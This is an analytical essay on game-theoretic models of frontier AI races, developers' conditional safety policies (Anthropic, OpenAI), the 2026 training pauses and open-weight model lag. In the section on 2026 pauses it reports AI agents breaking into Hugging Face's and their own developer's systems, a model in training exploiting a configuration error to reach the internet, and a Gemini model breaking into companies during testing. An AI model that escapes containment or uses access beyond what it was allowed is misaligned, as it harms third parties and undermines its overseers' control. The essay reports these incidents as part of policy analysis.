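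U = [1 − F(m)] · p · x^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + ... + xN^α) − F(m)

Every player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and p is the value of winning relative to that loss. The fraction is the player's chance of winning. The number α measures how strongly the contest favors the most powerful technology.

If a player is more careful than one of its rivals, its restraint doesn't lower m, so it protects nobody and only reduces the player's chance of winning. The player therefore gains by loosening its restrictions until it matches its least restrained rival. All players end up equally restrained, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others do.

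The player with the highest p has the most to gain by going further, so its preferences alone determine which levels can last. If p now stands for that player's value, a shared level x below the maximum can last only if

α · (N − 1)p / (N(N + p)) ≤ ε(x)

Here ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1%. The left side measures the temptation to loosen restrictions, and the right side measures the deterrent. If α is large enough, no restraint lasts, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

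Maximum recklessness by every player is always an equilibrium too, because a player that alone holds back gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Polborn focuses on the least risky equilibrium, following Hirshleifer's view that players in a weakest-link game will naturally settle on the best one. That may be optimistic, since the large groups in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments settled on the worst one.

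### Are two rivals the worst case?

Polborn concludes that two rivals are more dangerous than three or more. With more rivals, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as fatal to the player that causes it.

The conclusion depends on p. When a third rival joins, the incentive term (N − 1)p / (N(N + p)) changes from p / (2(2 + p)) to 2p / (3(3 + p)). This is a decrease only if p is below 1. Polborn includes this condition in his proof but omits it from his closing remarks. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the least risky equilibrium, using his example in which risk rises in proportion to x, with α set at 3.

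| Value of winning (p) | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 4 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 31.0% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 60.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% |

Three rivals are the worst case when p is between 1 and 5, and four are the worst when it is between 5 and 11.

A player with a p of 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for victory or catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet, and he is probably right. But only the most reckless player's p affects the outcome, so the others' caution doesn't protect them if even one player would accept.

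His comparison also keeps the highest p fixed as rivals join, but real newcomers have their own preferences. Two players with a p of 0.1 face a 6.7% chance of catastrophe. Adding a third player with the same p lowers it to 6.1%, but adding one with a p of 0.5 raises it to 22.2%. With more developers, it is more likely that one of them wants very badly to win, just as a larger group is more likely to include an extreme optimist.

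### Models in which more rivals mean more risk

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about how the number of firms affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

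Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because each firm can pursue both speed and safety.

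The models disagree partly because they give developers different reasons to worry about their own carelessness. In Polborn's 2025 model, a player that loosens its restrictions from the shared level faces all of the added danger, however many rivals it has. In the 2013 race, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, so each team gives the danger less weight as the number of teams grows. The 2026 model is also a race to be first, which probably explains part of the reversal. The rest comes from its assumption that safety uses resources firms need for speed.

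Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how much this point matters by solving the same model of an AI race under two assumptions. Labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to catch up.

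If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure from the contest is proportional to Polborn's incentive term, (N − 1)p / (N(N + p)), where p is the prize divided by what a surviving lab is worth without the prize. Gan sets p at 3, so the pressure peaks at three labs and then declines, as in the table above. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because each new lab adds its own danger.

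In Gan's main version, the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, N, so each lab accounts for only 1/N of it. This multiplies the contest pressure by N, giving (N − 1)p / (N + p), which always rises as more labs join.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
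| Three rival labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five rival labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose that pace. The 95% is a ceiling because the model reserves the other 5% for safety research. These figures are not forecasts, but Gan uses the model to work out how the labs would respond to a change. For example, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the three labs would use part of the gain to go faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

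The two 2026 models also differ on whether one careful lab can slow the others. The Harris School of Public Policy article reports that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down. In Gan's model, if one lab in an even race among N labs slows down slightly, its rivals do the same only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it. Otherwise they speed up. The multiple is three with three labs and eight with four, so restraint by one lab is less likely to spread in a larger field.

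### When a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two developers racing to deploy AGI. AGI is worth V to the first developer and nothing to the second, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both developers lose D. Leading is therefore worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and following is worth −(1 − π)D. Because the loss D appears in both, a developer prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, even though leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

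With a cost of 1, a 90% chance of safety and a catastrophic loss of 50, a developer will deploy once AGI is worth 1.1, even though the expected payoff is negative until AGI is worth 6.7. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss is 500 instead, the upper limit rises to 56.7, but the developer still deploys at 1.1.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival is even more eager to deploy. If it puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 88%, it counts the two-point difference as a benefit worth 1 (2% of 50). This benefit covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would be willing to deploy an AGI worth almost nothing. As remedies, the paper proposes liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. Developers have less reason to hurry as the second developer's share gets closer to half.

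The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a developer faces the same danger whether it waits or deploys, because its rival will deploy an equally risky system at once. If the rival would wait too, holding back would avoid the expected loss, (1 − π)D, and a larger catastrophe would be a stronger reason to hold back.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many advocates of racing describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this description. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers and argue that racing itself makes rivals more likely to race.

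The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows when the prisoner's dilemma fails to describe an AI race. Suppose each side's payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for a catastrophe. If both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

| Chance of catastrophe | What the rival does | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from building |
|---|---|---|---|
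| 5% | Pauses | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | Builds | −1.40 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pauses | 0 | −1.00 |
| 20% | Builds | −2.60 | −1.80 |

When the chance of catastrophe is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is better only if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds p / (1 + p), where p is the value of winning relative to the loss from catastrophe. Here p is one ninth, so the threshold is 10%.

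Amodei and Musk have both given odds of at least 10%, so the essay concludes that an agreement to pause is possible in principle. One reader objected that rapid progress might save a leader from dying of old age, which would make the prize far larger. At a p of 1, developers would switch from building to pausing only when the odds reached 50%. Developers also disagree about the odds, and one that puts them at 5% will want to build even if all its rivals put them at 20% and are ready to pause. The most optimistic developer can therefore again decide for everyone.

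Pausing in a stag hunt also requires trust. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% should pause only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will. If it puts the chance at 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. With three rivals that decide independently and must all pause, it needs to be about 76% sure of each to be 44% sure of all three.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) recall that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

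In one model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though perhaps later than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. When each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop under any circumstances, low trust makes disaster certain.

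*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets firms pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. Greater danger therefore deters these firms, unlike the developers in *Strategic Preemption*, because each firm can see and respond to the other's restraint. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

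*Racing to the precipice* finds nearly the opposite, that information is dangerous. The teams in its model choose their precautions once and can't react, so learning that a rival is close only makes them hurry. Real companies can react, so the newer models are more realistic on this point. But *Racing to Ruin* finds that when trust is moderate, somewhat faster news can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

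A model of the same choice from RAND, an American research organization, falls between these views. According to *Strategic Preemption*, the RAND model is a prisoner's dilemma that becomes a coordination game when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. But the RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, while the developers in *Strategic Preemption* are already racing and expect their rival to continue.

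### Competing to be the safest

Competition could also make developers more careful if customers, staff or governments favored the safest company. In Polborn's model, α would be lower if buyers cared less about raw power. With two rivals and a p of 0.1, reducing α from 30 to 3 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 41.7% to 6.7%. If buyers actively preferred restrained products, a careful developer might no longer gain by matching the least restrained developer.

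There is some evidence that companies match one another's promises. Altman, for example, followed Amodei in promising access for outside evaluators, and Fudenberg and Koh note that rival leaders also supported Amodei's call to slow down. But OpenAI has granted less access than Altman promised, and it is easy to support a slowdown before any company has to act on it.

Firms may also have motives other than reputation. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Some critics suspect that firms support regulation because it would protect the profits of established companies.

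The AI Safety Index suggests that reputation gives companies only a weak incentive to improve safety. No company's score rose much between December 2025 and July 2026. The July edition's new indicators may have held some scores down, but if companies were competing hard on safety, at least some scores should have risen a lot.

Reputation probably works best for harms that customers suffer themselves. A business whose AI agent cheats on its tasks has good reason to switch to one that doesn't. But it gains almost nothing by paying more for a model that slightly lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, because everyone else shares the benefit. The index's best grade for controlling very advanced AI was a D+, which would fit this explanation.

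### What could test these models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people in two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%.

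The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but there was no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their opponents' behavior did. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of those versions.

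The models predict this kind of pull toward the less careful player. But the researchers found it in exploratory analyses after their planned tests had failed, so the result needs to be replicated. Their game also had no shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, with language models as the players. A version with human players and a shared catastrophe, run in groups of two, three and four, would directly test whether two rivals are the worst case.

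If Polborn is right, developers' restraint should converge on a single level. Among the eight companies in both editions of the AI Safety Index, the gap between the highest and lowest scores instead widened from 1.69 to 2.19 points. But the index covers many practices that have little to do with winning a race, so a better test would be to repeatedly measure one safeguard that puts developers at a competitive disadvantage.

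Gan's model depends on how labs divide their computing power and how much business a head start wins. Researchers could estimate the value of a head start from customers' spending, but they would need companies to disclose how they allocate computing. The most useful record might be the number of days each developer spends testing a model before release. If rivalry reduces care, that number should fall when a competitor launches a better model and rise when a developer has a comfortable lead. Researchers would have to allow for improvements in testing, since a shorter test can be just as thorough if AI does more of the work.

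## Safety policies that depend on what rival developers do

Two of the four frontier developers apply weakest-link reasoning in their safety policies, making some precautions depend on what rivals do. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delaying its most powerful future models only if it is well ahead of its competitors or if they are careful too. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax some safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

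### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped could no longer study safety or benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

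Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ little for models that could help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, since Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own. They differ much more for AI that could automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its model, and that the developer's own chief executive couldn't get around its rules on use. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work and risk reports that outsiders review. The company says it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI by itself.

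An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
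- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the February reasoning almost word for word. Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, but an earlier revision clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026).

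The second commitment weakens as the field grows, because a single careless competitor cancels it. Suppose each competitor with a highly capable model independently has an 80% chance of being able to make the required argument. The chance that all of them can make it is 51% with three competitors and 13% with nine.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI's rule appears in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests models for severe risks and protects against them. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could create a new route. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also while it is developing a Critical one.

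OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust these requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause in OpenAI's framework sets four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
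- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

The clause is headed "Marginal risk", which means the risk a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

The clause seems to have survived so far. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. But the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when it disclosed that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards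 safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that on 28 September the company was still working on rules that would require structured safety documentation before a frontier training run could continue. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new version of the framework. The rewrite could still remove or extend the clause.

The two policies treat ignorance about rivals differently.

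| What the company knows about its rivals | Anthropic, for highly capable models | OpenAI, for High or Critical models |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Must delay until the risk is contained | Must keep its full safeguards |
| All close rivals are careful | Must at least match them, and delay if necessary | Must keep its full safeguards |
| A rival is close, but its safeguards are unknown | No commitment to delay | Must keep its full safeguards |
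| A rival has released a poorly guarded system | No commitment to delay | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |

OpenAI needs evidence to relax its standard, whereas Anthropic needs evidence before its commitment to delay applies. Developers disclose little about their safeguards, so the third row is probably the usual situation. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. OpenAI's rule is stricter when evidence is lacking, provided the company applies it honestly.

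### How one careless release could lower several standards

OpenAI's second condition is easiest to meet where the weakest-link rule holds exactly. Suppose attackers succeed half the time with one careless developer's model and 1% of the time with each of three others, so they use the careless developer's model. If the other three developers relax their safeguards until attackers would succeed 40% of the time, the attackers' success rate doesn't change at first, because the careless developer's model is still the easiest to misuse.

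If the careless developer later fixes its model so that attacks succeed only 1% of the time, attackers will turn to the three models on which attacks succeed 40% of the time. One bad release will then have left the public less protected, even though its developer has corrected the mistake. OpenAI's clause has no rule for when the company would restore its former requirements.

Accidents are different, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a developer's own system safer. If three developers each have a 1% risk of an accident and a fourth has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one accident is 12.7%, as before. If the three careful developers respond by letting their own risks rise to 9%, still slightly below the fourth's, that chance rises to 32.2%.

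That increase is clearly significant, so OpenAI's second condition should rule it out. The condition is harder to enforce against smaller changes. If each of the three lets its risk rise from 1% to 2%, a developer that looks only at its own change will count less than one percentage point of added risk, but together the changes add 2.6 points. A developer would also have to count its rivals' likely reactions, which the clause doesn't explicitly require.

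The marginal-risk argument is more convincing for some kinds of misuse than for AI self-improvement, although OpenAI's clause covers both. A criminal who can already get dangerous help elsewhere gains little from a second source, but a second AI system that its developer can't control adds to the danger from the first.

### Can every developer use the same excuse?

Anthropic has a serious argument for continuing to develop frontier models. If a careful developer stops for long enough, it leaves the frontier to less careful ones, loses some of its influence over rivals and governments, and may lose access to the models it needs for safety research.

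A careful developer makes everyone safer by staying in the field only if it lowers the other developers' risks by enough to offset the risk from its own system. In the example above, if one of the three careful developers shut down and the others' risks stayed the same, the chance of an accident would fall from 12.7% to 11.8%, because there would be one fewer system to go wrong. The developer should stay if its research and example keep the careless developer's risk at 10% when it would otherwise be 12%, but should leave if its competition makes the others hurry.

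Amodei thinks that Anthropic leads other companies to improve their safety practices. When a new employee joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this method but worries that some applicants may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit, misleading rivals about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. Since he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, he thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He adds that a company could set an example from second place, so Anthropic's argument doesn't show that it needs to lead.

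Letting each company apply the argument to itself is also a problem, because the argument holds only for a developer that is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. At least one of the four frontier developers must fail that test, and may not know it. Each sees its own precautions in detail and its rivals' only from outside, and each has a commercial reason to think well of itself. All four could therefore carry on because each expects a less responsible company to take its place. A developer in that position could still say what evidence would make it stop, and at what point it would do so even if its rivals didn't. Anthropic's current commitments don't specify such a point for when a careless rival is close behind.

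### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused some frontier work in which models could run code or use the internet after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security requirements. By 18 August it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

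A second stoppage followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

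OpenAI paused in September without an agreement from its rivals. Its leaders later said that the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage and that they didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The pause is evidence that a developer can stop alone despite competition. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July the company's agents had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and few companies would keep running a system that had just broken into their own network.

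The August pause also fits the part of the Preparedness Framework that applies regardless of what rivals do, which requires safeguards during the development of a model with Critical capability. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached that level and stopped work until it could protect the model better. The requirement therefore seems to have influenced a frontier developer under heavy competition, at least for a few weeks.

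Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

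Anthropic's policy probably didn't require any of this. Its first commitment applies only when no competitor is close, and Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay therefore shows that a company can be more careful than a conditional policy requires, and how much now depends on what its leaders decide at the time. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

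Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to accept a delay. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and better security for its weights protects its most valuable property. A smaller company with less money might find a six-week delay much harder to accept.

### What rivals released meanwhile

Google kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article that mocks Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. On 18 September, Google had disclosed an incident of its own, in which a Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test in May. According to KTVU, Google reported this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

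The dates don't show that Google took advantage of anyone's pause, although the sequence looks like what Anthropic's policy predicts, with one company slowing down while another goes ahead. Companies usually prepare a model for months before its release, so Google had probably trained most or all of these models before OpenAI's September pause. All four came out before Anthropic announced its delay. A better test would be whether Google, Meta or OpenAI starts its next large training run earlier or later because of that delay, but companies rarely publish those dates.

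OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but published safety documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Without the pauses, it might have earned more revenue or had a larger lead, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept it in the leading group in late November.

The 2026 pauses were also short. If a developer is three months ahead and its rivals keep their pace, a six-week delay halves its lead, and an 11-day pause shortens it by about an eighth. A six-month pause would leave it three months behind. The pauses therefore show that a frontier developer can stop alone for weeks and remain at the frontier. Anthropic's warning about losing the ability to do safety research concerns much longer pauses, which no frontier developer has tried.

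The public also can't tell how much safer the pauses made anyone. OpenAI could use the time to repair specific faults in how it contained its models, but it is much harder to know whether six more weeks of alignment work will change the goals of Anthropic's next model.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He argued that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, joint efforts by industry and democratic governments to control the pace of progress, and cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

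The White House accord later that month offered much less. It is voluntary, so a company that suspects its rivals of ignoring it can ignore it too. The same suspicion is why the companies' own policies are conditional.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law, arguing that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He still opposes halting AI development, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the premise that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. Under his proposal, American frontier developers would have to assess each new frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release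 it. Regulators could block any of these steps if they found the risk unacceptable.

Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successor, except for safety work. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. His company, Anthropic, already imposes such a wait on itself, but it lasts only 14 days, Freedom Bunker reports. If so, Amodei would accept a wait roughly four to six times as long if rivals had to follow the same rule. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition reduces caution, although he may be asking for more than he expects to get.

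A law would shift the weakest link to foreign developers and the regulator. American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind. The rules would also depend on one regulator's judgment. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that in his plan Amodei writes a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also thinks the largest companies would write the rules in their own favor.

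Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal hours after Amodei's essay. They want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that could change as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. A company that took more precautions would then not be at a disadvantage to its competitors. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

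It would also need a measure that works the same way at every company. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. They also don't reflect gains that a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A rival that doubted those values would still have the same reason to base its caution on its own guess about what OpenAI was doing.

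## Open-weight releases and the restraint of other developers

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a unilateral step in AI, because one developer can do it alone and no rival can block or reverse it. Developers can only guess how well a closed rival guards its models. Once a rival publishes a model's weights, other developers know that everyone who downloads them decides which safeguards to keep.

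A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute, describes the controls that the developer permanently gives up. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, block particular users and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

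The opposite mistake, wrongly withholding the weights, is easy to correct because the developer can publish them later. So even a developer that expects publication to do slightly more good than harm has reason to wait if it will learn something in the meantime.

As in the 2016 model of the curse, a harmful release becomes more likely as more developers are able to make it. Suppose publishing a certain kind of AI model has a true value of −1, and six developers could do it, the same number as the Chinese companies named earlier as close behind the frontier. If they judged independently, at least one would publish 64.5% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a lone developer. Correlated errors would lower that figure, and commercial reasons to publish would raise it.

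### Which kinds of restraint an open model undoes

Anthropic has withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from the general public since April 2026. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that freely available models had already caught up. Whether open models undermine closed developers' restraint depends on what those developers are withholding.

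Refusing dangerous requests is the easiest kind of restraint to undo. If a closed model refuses someone, they can use an open model that can do the same task, as the weakest-link rule predicts. They don't need their own data center, because hosting companies rent out access to published models. The refusals still protect against dangerous tasks that only the closed model can do.

A closed developer may also delay releasing a capability. Suppose it finishes a model with a dangerous new ability and decides to wait twelve months before releasing it. If open models trail by four months and an open developer carries on at its usual pace, that developer will publish a model with the same ability four months later. The delay then keeps the ability from the public for four months at most, or less if another closed developer releases a similar model sooner. In general, a delay keeps an ability from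 the public for the length of the delay or the lag of the open models, whichever is shorter.

For the remaining eight months, the closed developer would withhold a model with safeguards while people could already get similar capabilities without them. The first four months can still be valuable if defenders use them. AISI calls this lag a preparation time, in which organizations with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities. Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. A closed developer that withheld such a model from everyone would waste the preparation time.

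An open release undermines keeping weights secret less than it undermines some other forms of restraint. Nobody can get a stronger closed model's weights from a weaker open one, so secrecy still protects the closed model's extra capabilities. Secrecy matters less as the gap in capability shrinks, because a thief gains less by stealing the closed model.

Slowing the frontier is the hardest kind of restraint to assess. If all the frontier developers stopped for six months, an open developer four months behind that kept its pace would catch up after four months and be two months ahead when the others resumed. But it might not keep its pace. American officials accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation (training a model on the output of a better one), and a company that relies on this would have nothing new to copy during the pause. Chinese developers are also short of computing power.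 ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 25 times as high.

Slowing frontier development also protects against accidents that only more capable systems could cause. Open models don't bring those accidents closer while they trail the frontier. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of a new system, even if open models keep improving at their current rate.

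### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high as a given open model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI has made similar comparisons using its own index and narrower tests, and AISI has compared models on hacking tasks.

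| What the test measures | Date of estimate | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, GLM-5.2 (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
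| Cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

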